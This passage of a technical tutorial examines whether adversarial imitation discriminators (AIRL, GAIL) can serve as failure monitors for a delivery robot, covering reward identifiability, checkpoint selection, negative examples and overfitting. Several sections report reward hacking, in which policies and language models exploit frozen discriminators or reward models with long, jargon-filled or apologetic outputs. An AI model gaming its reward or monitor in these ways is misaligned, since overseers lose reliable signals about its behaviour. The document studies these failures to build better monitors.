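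The failure of f to distinguish good states from bad ones is a special case of reward shaping. With deterministic transitions, f at equilibrium equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), the true reward shaped with the value function as its potential. Klassen notes that this potential makes the optimal value of every state zero, so the top of the staircase and the clear corridor have the same optimal value under f.

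### When g recovers the true reward

Fu and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, h absorbs all of the shaping and leaves g free of it, up to a constant. The true reward and g must both depend only on the state, transitions must be deterministic, training must have reached the optimal f, and the environment must satisfy a condition they call decomposability.

At the optimum, the two ways of writing f must agree on every possible step:

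$$g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Moving all the terms in s to one side leaves γ[V(s′) − h(s′)] on the other. The terms in s don't depend on where the robot goes next, so V − h must be the same at every state reachable in one step from s. Fu and colleagues call two such states linked, and they also count two states as linked if a chain of links connects them. The environment is decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Then V − h is the same at every state, and g can differ from r only by a constant.

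This can fail, for example, when a robot on a floor of black and white tiles must move to an adjacent tile of the other colour at each step. No tile then leads to both a black tile and a white one, so the two colours are not linked. With γ = 0.99, adding 3 to the reward on every black tile and subtracting 3.03 on every white tile doesn't change the robot's best behaviour, because the two amounts cancel over each pair of steps. AIRL could therefore learn g with or without these changes. If it learned the changed version and the true rewards were near zero, an alarm set at −3 would go off on every white tile. Letting the robot stand still solves the problem, because a tile and its neighbour can then both be reached from the same tile.

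Restricting the reward to states helps it stay correct when the effects of actions change. Fu and colleagues give the example of a junction where one action leads to a rewarded state and another to a penalised one. Moving the rewards from the states onto the two actions leaves the best policy unchanged. But if someone then swaps where the actions lead, the learner keeps choosing the formerly good action and ends up in the penalised state. A state-only reward avoids this problem, but it can't reward or penalise actions themselves. The delivery robot's state includes its speed and its distance from people, so g could penalise driving fast near someone, but it couldn't penalise a jerky wheel command until the jerk showed up in the state.

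### What the original experiments found

Fu and colleagues first tested whether AIRL could recover the true reward in randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The true reward was 1 for acting from one particular state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL recovered this reward when g took only the state as input. When g also took the action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage instead. Fu and colleagues then drew new transition rules and trained new policies on the learned rewards. Policies trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, while those trained on the action-dependent reward did only marginally better than acting at random.

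The larger tests used simulated bodies. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the opening in the wall moved from one side to the other between training and testing. Only AIRL with a state-only g produced policies that consistently reached the goal. The action-dependent rewards encouraged the old path, which was now blocked.

In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, after which the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. These are the average scores over five runs on the disabled ant:

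| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Policy trained on the state-only reward of GAN-GCL, which scores whole trajectories | −43.4 |
| GAIL policy carried over unchanged | −58.8 |

The AIRL ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, while the other ants did not move forwards at all. This is good evidence that g captured something about the goal beyond the expert's gait, although the policy reached only 41% of the score available with the true reward. Restricting g to states also worsened ordinary imitation on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where the score fell from 1,840 with an action-dependent g to 892 with a state-only one.

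In the simulated-body experiments, g was a linear function of the state and only h was a neural network, which limits how far these results carry over to a monitor. A linear function may be enough to reward forward motion, but a linear function of position can't single out a staircase in the middle of a building, because the function's lowest value always lies at an edge.

Successful transfer also doesn't show that a reward will work as a monitor. Ng and colleagues' theorem holds under any transition rules, as long as the shaping term uses the actual next state. The shaped rewards of 5, −5 and 1 could therefore train a perfect policy in a new building and still set off a false alarm on every good delivery.

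### The dispute over transfer

Later experiments were less favourable to AIRL. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, learned rewards for four simulated robots under normal gravity, then used those rewards to train new policies under gravity that varied between episodes. After each policy update, they checked whether the policy's learned and true rewards had changed in the same direction, which would happen half the time by chance.

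| Robot | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, action-dependent | Luo and colleagues' own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 57% | 53% | 91% |
| HalfCheetah | 29% | 51% | 92% |
| Hopper | 56% | 24% | 93% |
| Walker2d | 61% | 42% | 94% |

This test is closer to monitoring than Fu and colleagues' test, because it measures how well the score distinguishes better behaviour from worse. The state-only reward was barely better than a coin flip on three robots and much worse on the fourth. Luo and colleagues' own method trains the discriminator on an encoding that carries as little information as possible about the next state, and averages discriminators from different stages of training. Their results show that a learned reward can rank policies well under changed gravity, although AIRL's did not.

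Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that decomposability is not enough to identify the reward, because it concerns which states can follow which and ignores how much control the actions give. If only one action exists, every state may be linked to every other, but demonstrations reveal nothing about the reward because the expert never chooses. Under their corrected condition, demonstrations identify a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked, provided that transitions are deterministic or each state offers at least as many independent actions as it has possible successors.

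Two papers from 2024 defend AIRL. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the poor transfer to the algorithm that other researchers used to train the policy. Many had switched to soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns efficiently from old data and adds its own entropy bonus. Zhang and colleagues derive the reward that AIRL would recover with SAC and find an extra term containing the expert's action probabilities. Since those probabilities depend on the training environment, so does the reward. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses only fresh data, and then using SAC to train the new policy.

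They tried this on five transfers, three between mazes and two from the ordinary ant to ants with disabled or lengthened legs. In all five, the combination performed nearly as well as a policy trained on the true reward, whereas rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. These results support the practical advice well, at least for mazes and ants. The explanation is less certain, because an entropy bonus doesn't always ruin the reward. Fu and colleagues' successful runs also used one, with a weight of 0.1 on the ant and 1.0 in the maze.

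In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) make the same recommendation for a different reason. They argue that learning from old data makes the updates noisier and the recovered reward less stable. PPO and SAC differ in both their use of old data and their treatment of entropy, so comparing the two algorithms can't show which difference is responsible.

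Both papers also replace decomposability with a condition on the matrix P, which holds the probabilities of moving between states, or of staying put, under the expert's policy. They require P − I to have rank n − 1, where I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states. This means that the expert must eventually settle into a single connected set of states. The first paper illustrates the difference with a three-state example. From the middle state, the expert goes to each of the three states with equal probability, and it can never leave either outer state. All three states are linked, but the expert can end up in either outer state, so the rank is 1 instead of the required 2.

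The new condition does not guarantee recovery. The robot on the tiled floor satisfies the condition because it can get from any tile to any other, but its behaviour does not rule out the spurious rewards of 3 and −3.03. The proof averages over the expert's actions, which discards the comparisons between actions that carry the information. It then solves the resulting equations with the difference between the learned and true rewards set to zero, which assumes the conclusion.

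The second paper argues that the rank condition almost always holds in large environments. It treats the transition probabilities in P as random and shows that P − I then has exactly one singular value equal to zero, with the rest close to 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states give the same result. But a random matrix lets the robot jump from the lobby to almost anywhere in the building in one step, whereas a real robot can reach only nearby states. The paper allows for a few obstacles, but acknowledges that its theory covers only limited prior information of this kind. The mathematics therefore doesn't fully support its conclusion that AIRL's design is not to blame for poor transfer.

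More recent evidence is mixed. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) evaluates learned rewards on ship routes in the Arctic. New agents trained on a nonlinear AIRL reward reached unfamiliar destinations in 59% of episodes, against 9% for random movement. Agents trained on the state-only g of a standard AIRL discriminator did best, at 81%. However, complete routes computed from the nonlinear reward were at least 12 times too long, so a reward that gets most ships to port can still rate very poor routes highly.

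### What demonstrations can identify

Better training can't remove the underlying difficulty. Cao and colleagues prove that, for an expert who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, any value function v is compatible with the observed policy. With the bonus given a weight of 1, the matching reward is

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

We could assign the top of the staircase the highest value in the building and still find a reward under which the demonstrator behaved optimally. An environment with 16 states and 4 actions, like the ones in Fu and colleagues' first test, has 64 rewards to determine. The expert's action probabilities must add up to 1 in each state, so they supply only 48 independent numbers and leave the values of the 16 states undetermined.

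*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) applies the same point to AIRL. At equilibrium, training identifies the advantage f, but splitting f into g and a shaping term does not determine which part is the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where demonstrations determine the reward only up to shaping, and only for behaviour that an optimal policy has some chance of producing. The second limit matters for safety because a state the expert never enters could have any reward.

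Extra information can fill the gap, and each kind asks something different of the engineer.

Cao and colleagues show that observing experts who share a reward in two sufficiently different environments identifies that reward up to a constant. For the delivery robot, this could mean recording the demonstrator before and after a change to the building's layout. If the change is small, minor errors in estimating the demonstrator's policy can cause large errors in the estimated reward.

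AIRL assumes that the expert's reward depends only on the state, and in a small environment an engineer can partly test this. Cao and colleagues give a set of equations that has a solution only if some state-only reward explains the expert's policy. With 16 states and 4 actions, comparing three of the actions with the fourth in each state gives 48 equations in 16 unknowns, so an expert whose reward also depends on the action will usually fail the test.

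The lecture note describes a method from economics that uses an anchor action, whose payoff is known in every state. Suppose the demonstrator can always stop and call for help, which ends the delivery with a payoff of 0. The log-probability of calling for help is then 0 − V(s), so V(s) is the negative of that log-probability. If the demonstrator calls for help 0.1% of the time in a clear corridor and 90% of the time at the top of the stairs, V is 6.9 in the corridor and 0.1 at the stairs, which separates two situations that f could not.

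Other researchers settle the ambiguity by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to pick one of the compatible rewards. This gives the estimation a definite target, but the chosen reward may not be the expert's actual reward.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) offers a way to decide whether the remaining ambiguity matters. It catalogues which changes to a reward leave a given kind of data unaffected, and which leave a given use of the reward unaffected. The ambiguity is harmless if every change that leaves the data unaffected also leaves the use unaffected. Shaping affects neither demonstrations nor the training of a policy in the same environment, so AIRL can imitate well without finding the true reward. But shaping does affect a per-step alarm, because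 it changes the reward at individual steps.

### Which output to monitor

D and the logit are poor choices for a fully trained discriminator. Near equilibrium, their remaining variation comes mostly from estimation error and small differences between the policy and the expert. As with GAIL, they can also be higher for a less common action than for the expert's usual one.

The best-founded output is f, provided that a low value is taken to mean only that the demonstrator would rarely have done this here. That is useful for catching erratic driving, but it won't reveal that the robot is already in trouble if the robot is responding as the demonstrator would. In stochastic environments, f also depends on which next state followed, so a single low value may be due to an unlucky transition rather than a bad choice of action.

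Anyone who wants to monitor task success has to consider g, and should treat it as a hypothesis to test. An easy first check is to train several discriminators from different random starts and compare their g values after subtracting each one's average. They should agree on which states are bad, and disagreement at the staircase would mean that training had not determined the reward there. Agreement is weaker evidence, since a linear g, for example, would miss the same hazards every time. The most important check is to compare g with independently labelled failures.

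Even when g recovers the reward, it does so only up to an unknown constant, so a threshold for g has to come from that discriminator's own scores on good runs. Summing g over a whole delivery is also risky, because the constant is added at every step and shifts the totals of longer deliveries more.

In principle, h could give the earliest warning, because the value of the robot's state falls before a failure occurs. But even a perfectly recovered h estimates how well the expert would do from the current state. If an expert driver could still stop the robot short of the stairs, h may stay high while the robot carries on towards them. h is also the part that demonstrations alone don't constrain at all, so it needs the same tests as g before an engineer connects it to an alarm.

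## Choosing the training checkpoint and the negative examples

All of these outputs change during training, so anyone using the discriminator as a monitor has to choose a checkpoint, meaning the weights saved at one point in training. That choice also determines the negative examples, because the score compares each action with what the policy was doing around that time. The last checkpoint is often the worst for catching failures, even though it is the obvious choice.

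### How the score of one failure drifts

Suppose the delivery robot sometimes clips door frames. Clipping makes up 0.1% of the demonstrator's steps. It makes up 50% of the policy's steps early in training, when the robot can barely steer, then 5% midway and 0.1% at the end. A perfect discriminator would give these scores:

| Checkpoint | Policy's share of clipping | Score for clipping | Logit for clipping | Score for all other driving |
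|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 0.002 | −6.2 | 0.67 |
| Middle | 5% | 0.02 | −3.9 | 0.51 |
| Late | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The damage to the door frame is the same in every row, and only the comparison policy changes. An alarm threshold of 0.01 catches every clip with the early discriminator and none with the other two. A higher threshold lets the middle checkpoint detect the clips, but no threshold works for the late one, which gives clipping and ordinary driving the same score. By then the robot rarely clips anything, but a worn tyre could make it start again, and the alarm would be needed to detect that.

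A real network changes more gradually than the formula implies, because each update adjusts the existing weights instead of solving the problem afresh. A discriminator from late in training may therefore keep giving clipping a low score for a while, although nothing in the loss makes it do so. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) shows the drift in an experiment where an agent learned to follow an expert through an L-shaped maze. The researchers compared the rewards for moves from one fixed position at different stages of training. The adversarial reward kept changing with the policy, while the paper's own reward, which is learned from the expert data alone, stayed the same. That reward is closer to a measure of typicality than to a density ratio, so it doesn't depend on a comparison policy that changes during training.

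### What a replay buffer changes

Many training programs keep a replay buffer, a store of behaviour from earlier versions of the policy, and draw the negative examples from it. Kostrikov and colleagues brought this into adversarial imitation to reduce how much practice the policy needs. If the buffer holds equal amounts of behaviour from the three stages above, clipping makes up 18.4% of the negatives and scores 0.005, while all other driving scores 0.55. The gap remains after the policy has stopped clipping, as long as the early runs stay in the buffer.

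Weighting the stored steps can correct for the old data. *Learning from Guided Play* (2021) gives the exact objective, which multiplies the loss on each stored step by the step's frequency under the current policy divided by its frequency in the buffer. In practice the paper leaves these weights out, as earlier work did, so its discriminators compare the expert with the buffer and not with the current policy. Leaving them out is an advantage for a monitor, because with them clipping would get a weight of about 0.005 and its score would go back to 0.5 at the end of training.

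Buffer size then matters a good deal. Once the buffer fills up and discards the early third, the score for clipping rises from 0.005 to 0.04, and it keeps rising as the middle runs are discarded too. *EvIL* (2024) avoids this by storing the trajectories of all past policies. It also occasionally restarts the policy from scratch, because a discriminator can otherwise overfit to the states that one learner visits.

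*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) studies the choice of negatives directly, using language models. A small "student" model learned to imitate responses from GPT-5 Chat, and a discriminator compared the two models' answers to the same prompts. Ma and colleagues worry about a student that first makes things up and then switches to refusing. The newest batch is then full of refusals, so the discriminator gets little training on invented answers, even though the student could start producing them again. They therefore draw half of each batch from a pool of earlier comparisons.

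In one run of 748 updates without the pool, the discriminator ranked 89% of fresh pairs correctly on average, but only 41% at its worst. A monitor saved at that worst checkpoint would usually have scored the student's answer above the teacher's. With the pool, the worst figure was 46%, and the number of updates with below-chance accuracy fell from six to one. The student was changing too, so these figures don't measure the discriminator alone. The pool reached back only 16 steps, which steadies the score from one checkpoint to the next, but a monitor that has to recognise the clumsy answers of early training needs a much longer record.

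### Earlier experience with images

Between 2017 and 2020, several groups tried to detect anomalies in images with the discriminators of generative adversarial networks (GANs). The method is now outdated for images, but it used the same idea as these behaviour monitors. The groups trained on normal data only, then reused the discriminator as an alarm.

Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard (2018), in *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN*, argued that a discriminator can detect only anomalies that resemble what its generator produced during training. They quoted the inventor of GANs, who warned that the discriminator "is not a generalized detector of weird things". They tested a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator, called a critic, returns an unbounded score instead of a probability. The critic's score looked useful for spotting outliers among points scattered around seven centres in a plane.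 But it failed on handwritten digits, where a critic trained on the digits 1 to 9 couldn't separate zeros from the rest.

Ravanbakhsh, Nabi and colleagues (2017) got better results on surveillance video in *Training Adversarial Discriminators for Cross-channel Abnormal Event Detection in Crowds*. They trained one network to turn frames of normal footage into maps of motion and another to do the reverse, then discarded both generators and ran the discriminators over small patches of new footage. This beat earlier detectors on standard benchmarks, where the anomalies included a vehicle driving through a university campus. Neither generator was trained to produce such a vehicle, so the result counts against the strict form of Haloui and colleagues' claim. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues concede that their discriminators had learned to separate real images from the generators' artefacts. They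 hypothesised that real anomalies would also score low, but the formula does not support this, because it leaves the score undefined for anything that neither source produces.

The choice of checkpoint mattered a great deal in *Old is Gold* (Zaheer, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which used a generator that reconstructs its input and a discriminator that scores the reconstruction. The discriminator's labels are reversed, with 0 for real. On video of a pedestrian walkway, the AUROC changed substantially from one pass through the training data to the next. Stopping at a peak requires labelled anomalies, which reusing a discriminator was meant to make unnecessary.

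Zaheer and colleagues stopped training the generator and gave the discriminator a short second round of training with new negative examples. Some came from a copy of the generator saved after the first pass through the data, when its reconstructions were still poor. They made others by blending two of these poor reconstructions and passing the result through the finished generator.

| Negatives in the second round | AUROC |
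|---|---|
| No second round | 92.9% |
| Old generator's output | 95.1% |
| Old generator's output and reprocessed blends | 98.1% |
| Old generator's output and raw blends | 88.5% |

Copies from any of the first ten passes worked about as well, and it no longer mattered much when the first round of training had stopped. The last row shows that training on hand-built negatives can leave the discriminator worse than before. In use, every image goes through the finished generator before the discriminator scores it. The raw blends had skipped that step, so they did not look like the anomalies the discriminator would later score.

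Wang, Zhang and Liu (2018), in *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried to prevent the same late decline by penalising the generator for producing normal-looking images. On a set of small photographs, this raised the average AUROC only from 64.7% to 65.7%. Putting the scores of several independently trained discriminators on a common scale and averaging them raised it to 68.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging out random variation between training runs.

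Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, disagreed that a discriminator must become useless once training converges. The argument for a score of 0.5 everywhere compares two complete distributions. In practice, they point out, training compares a finite set of real samples with a generator whose output varies continuously, and these can never match exactly. For a Wasserstein critic they prove that the best score at any point x the generator can produce, other than the training samples themselves, is

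$$D^*(x) = \max_i \big[ D^*(x_i) - \lVert x - x_i \rVert \big]$$

where the x_i are the training samples. The score falls with distance from the real data, so a generator that still produces the odd shirt with lopsided sleeves teaches the critic something about real oddities.

They then trained three generators and three discriminators together to widen the range of negative examples. For one detector, average AUROC rose from 80% to 86% on handwritten digits and from 61% to 69% on photographs. These detectors combined reconstruction error with the discriminator's internal features, so the gains don't show that the discriminator's output alone would be enough.

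Han and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover points the generator can't produce. This limit narrows the disagreement, because it is close to what Haloui and colleagues complained about. Distance from the nearest demonstration measures resemblance rather than task success.

### Successful runs among the negatives

Old behaviour helps partly because it contains more failures. A good policy's runs are mostly successes, but training still labels them negative. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) call these successes false negatives in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*.

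In theory, successful policy runs among the negative examples do little harm to the discriminator's ranking of successes above failures. If the demonstrator never fails and the policy succeeds 99% of the time, a perfect discriminator scores successes 0.503 and failures 0. A real discriminator has to learn this difference from a limited sample in which only 1% of the policy's runs are failures. For the other 99%, it can lower its loss only by finding quirks that separate the demonstrator's successes from the policy's, such as the range of the joystick.

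Żołna and colleagues measured the damage in BabyAI, a simulated grid world where an agent follows instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key". Their discriminator scored complete episodes, and the agent got a reward only at the end. As a diagnostic, they used the simulator's own record of success to remove successful episodes from the negatives. The agent never saw that record. The table gives success rates with the smallest set of demonstrations, a 64th of what behavioural cloning needed to solve each task:

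| Task | Ordinary GAIL | Successes removed | Purpose-built negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

The differences shrank to between one and five percentage points with the full set of demonstrations, so false negatives did the most harm when there were few demonstrations.

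The purpose-built negatives could be made without knowing which episodes had succeeded. Żołna and colleagues took the agent's episodes and swapped each instruction for a different one, so that even a perfect episode almost certainly failed at its new task. They also trained a second discriminator to tell finished demonstrations from ones they had cut short. For the delivery robot, an engineer could pair a run to room 12 with an order for room 30. This would teach the discriminator to recognise deliveries to the wrong office, which a score based on the demonstrator's driving style misses. The discriminator would need the order as an input and would have to judge whole runs, so the alarm might come late.

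Swapping instructions can also fail if the new instruction names an object that isn't in the room, because the discriminator can then identify the negative example from the first frame, regardless of what the agent does. Żołna and colleagues report the agent's success rates, not how well the discriminators ranked episodes. But the agent received a single reward at the end of each episode, so it couldn't increase its reward simply by staying alive longer. This makes the success rates better evidence about the score than they would be in ordinary GAIL.

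### When the monitor was also the reward

A discriminator left over from training is also handicapped as a monitor because the policy spent all of training learning to raise the discriminator's score. Raising the score removes failures where the score is right, but leaves them in place or encourages them where it is wrong.

Suppose an early policy has 100 equally common bad habits, and the discriminator scores 95 of them low and mistakenly scores 5 high. The monitor therefore catches 95% of that policy's failures. Training then removes 90 of the low-scoring habits and none of the high-scoring ones, so the monitor catches only half of the ten that remain. The robot is far safer, but testing the monitor on the old failures would greatly overstate how well it detects the remaining ones.

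*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example in which optimisation makes things actively worse. A system chooses among three outputs:

| Output | How often, before optimisation | True acceptability | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before optimisation, the reward looks trustworthy because its correlation with acceptability is 0.88. A system that fully maximises the reward produces only the third output, which raises the average reward from 0.55 to 0.64 but lowers average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.4. A monitor using the same score would rate the worst output highest.

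A student can learn to exploit a discriminator that is no longer updated. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, developed the method that Ma and colleagues later modified. In one comparison, they trained a discriminator on the answers of a fixed student, froze it, and used it as the reward for further training. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator with answers that ran up to 1,300 tokens and were quite unlike the teacher's. When they kept updating the discriminator alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

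Continual updating therefore gives some protection, because each new trick the policy finds soon appears among the negative examples. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) adds a discriminator to an existing reward to penalise musical accompaniment that earns reward without sounding like real music. But a monitor is a saved checkpoint, which no longer updates. In the usual training loop, the policy's last update also comes after the discriminator's. Engineers who keep fine-tuning the policy against the saved score are repeating Ye and colleagues' frozen experiment.

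Other learned rewards fail in similar ways. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to favour apologies, and the language model trained on it apologised so persistently that training collapsed. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal question-answering model's reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 over the first 45 training steps, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers had more citations and legal jargon. On a larger test, it got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows this kind of decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

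The decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks outputs perfectly, so optimising it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour behaviour that the policy can learn. Nobody can tell this from the score alone, so it is safer to monitor with a discriminator that never served as the reward. An engineer can train one after freezing the policy, much as Zaheer and colleagues did in their second round. It will probably share some of the old discriminator's errors, since it learns from the same demonstrations, but the policy has not been optimised against it directly.

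### A procedure for choosing

It helps to set up training to save the discriminator and samples of the policy's behaviour at regular intervals. The early samples are more useful than the early discriminators, because an engineer can reuse them later as negative examples.

The next step is to assemble a fixed test set and score it at every checkpoint. It should include demonstrations that played no part in training, good runs by the finished policy, harmless oddities such as detours, and staged or simulated failures. Some of the failures should come from the finished policy, since those are the ones that got past the reward. With a fixed set, any change in the scores comes from the discriminator, which was not true of Ma and colleagues' accuracy figures. Suppose four of the cases score as follows:

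| Case | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused demonstration | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Correct detour | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Rolling backwards | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Clipping a door frame | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Kendall's tau is a simple measure of rank agreement. It is the number of pairs of cases that two checkpoints put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four cases make six pairs. The early and middle checkpoints agree on all six, so tau is 1, even though the scores have changed. The early and late checkpoints agree on two and disagree on four, so tau is −0.33. A long stretch of checkpoints with high agreement is a reasonable place to look for a monitor. If neighbouring checkpoints disagree, the ranking depends on the arbitrary timing of the save.

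Checkpoints can agree on a ranking and still be wrong, because they may all have learned the same quirk of the joystick, so the ranking has to be checked against the labelled cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends tracking how any proxy measure relates to an independent judgement of quality on a stated reference set, and warns that the set will go out of date as the work changes. The earliest checkpoints need particular care, because if the first policy only spun on the spot, its discriminator may have learned to recognise little besides spinning.

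If no checkpoint ranks the feared failures below good runs, the remaining option is to change the negatives and train a new discriminator. The new negatives should include early behaviour, simulated versions of the failures that matter most, and as few successful runs as possible. For example, raising clipping to 10% of the negatives would lower its score to 0.01 whatever the current policy does. The simulated failures should go through the same sensors and processing as real runs, or the discriminator may learn to recognise the simulator. Even if the simulations look thorough, some early behaviour is still needed to cover failures that nobody thought to simulate.

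If an engineer tries many checkpoints and mixtures on the same labelled cases, one combination will eventually get a good AUROC by luck. The engineer should therefore choose the combination using half of the cases and report its AUROC on the other half.

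## Checking for overfitting and density-ratio error

The formula for a perfect discriminator assumes unlimited data, but a real one may learn from only a few dozen demonstrations. It can memorise them and then give low scores to the same expert driving on another day, which causes false alarms on good driving. It can also classify new expert driving correctly but get the density ratio wrong, returning a logit of −40 where the true value is −4. This error mostly affects thresholds and totals, though it can change the ranking too. Accuracy on the training data is high in both cases, so it can't be used to detect either error.

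### Testing for memorised demonstrations

The direct test for overfitting is to score demonstrations the discriminator never saw. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, trained AIRL discriminators on eight runs by an expert game-playing policy, then tested them on new runs by the same expert. They counted how often a discriminator labelled the new runs as non-expert, treating 50% as ideal and anything higher as overfitting.

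They tried this on Catcher, where a paddle catches falling blocks, and on Enduro, a racing game. Training the discriminator on more frames at a time cut the error rate drastically in both games. Replacing the raw images with a compressed encoding helped in Catcher only when there were few frames. In Enduro it helped a great deal, and a discriminator trained on 1,024 encoded frames had a lower error rate than one trained on about 16 times as many raw images. Raw images contain far more incidental detail that a network can memorise.

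The 50% target is right only when the policy already matches the expert. In Enduro, the expert scored over 400 points and the learned policies scored far fewer, so a perfect discriminator would have recognised most of the new expert runs. A recognition rate of 40% would have passed the test even though it indicated memorisation. Comparing the discriminator's scores for new and training demonstrations is safer, because a perfect discriminator would score the two alike.

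*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) made this comparison throughout training on a simulated robot arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object. The GAIL discriminator kept classifying its training demonstrations as successes and a fixed set of failed runs as failures, but it classified fewer of the held-out demonstrations as successes as training went on. A test set containing only training demonstrations and failures would not have revealed this overfitting.

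A discriminator can most easily memorise its demonstrations when the surroundings change from run to run. *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2020) studied games that create a new level for each episode. With 40 demonstrations, the discriminator's loss fell to zero very quickly because it could recognise the demonstrated levels and ignore the behaviour. When the policy trained only on those same 40 levels, the discriminator could no longer use the level to identify the demonstrations, and agents trained with the learned reward reached near-expert performance on new levels. Sestini and colleagues also took the reward from an earlier checkpoint, in case the last one had overfitted. For a delivery robot, the equivalent is to collect the negative examples on the same routes as the demonstrations.

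Xu and Denil's own remedy changes the loss. They treat the policy's behaviour as an unlabelled mixture in which a fraction η consists of successes, instead of labelling all of it negative. To estimate the loss on the failures, they take the loss from labelling all the policy's behaviour as failure and subtract η times the loss from labelling the demonstrations as failure. With η at 0.5, the discriminator recognised all the unused demonstrations throughout training and still rejected the failures. A lower η biased it towards classifying everything as failure, and a higher η biased it towards success.

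Minimising this loss separately at each state-action pair gives

$$D^* = \eta\,\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}$$

up to a maximum of 1. The method therefore reduces memorisation without changing what the score is based on. Driving over the flower bed and following the usual route both had a density ratio of 1, so with η at 0.5 both would still score 0.5.

### Regularisers and human demonstrations

A more common defence is a regulariser, a change to training that discourages a network from fitting its data too closely. Orsini and colleagues compared seven of them. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the network can stretch its input, gave the best policies overall. Three others did nearly as well: dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), weight decay (shrinking the network's weights), and the gradient penalty (discouraging steep changes in the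 score). The remaining three were mixup (training on blends of expert and policy examples), a bonus for uncertain outputs, and the positive-unlabelled loss.

Regularisation made little or no difference on the four easiest simulated robots, but it mattered on a simulated humanoid and on tasks with a five-fingered hand. Without a regulariser, the discriminator's best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, which suggests that slow learning can act as a regulariser.

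Human demonstrations needed more regularisation than machine-generated ones. On two tasks with both kinds of data, opening a door and hammering a nail, human data worked better with smaller discriminators, lower learning rates, and the positive-unlabelled loss rather than spectral normalisation. Orsini and colleagues suggest that human idiosyncrasies are easier to overfit. For example, people pause to think, and in these recordings they decided when the task was finished. Tucker, Sestini, Xu and their colleagues all used trained policies as experts, so their results may understate overfitting for a robot whose demonstrator was a person using a joystick.

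These rankings are based on the performance of the trained policies, and a regulariser could improve the policy without improving the discriminator's scores on new demonstrations. Later work by Chirra and colleagues has the same limitation. They tested their new reward formula under several of the same regularisers, and it beat GAIL's reward in three of five settings. The best reward therefore depends partly on the regulariser, but an engineer choosing a regulariser for a monitor still has to test the discriminator's scores directly.

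### A case where the true ratio is known

A discriminator that passes the held-out test can still misjudge the density ratio. Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, explain why with an example simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose a single measurement x, such as the smoothness of the steering, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is m for the expert and −m for the policy. The log density ratio is

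$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = -\frac{(x-m)^2}{2} + \frac{(x+m)^2}{2} = 2mx$$

where p is the expert's distribution and q the policy's. The expert's average x is m, so the log ratio averages 2m² over the expert's behaviour. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

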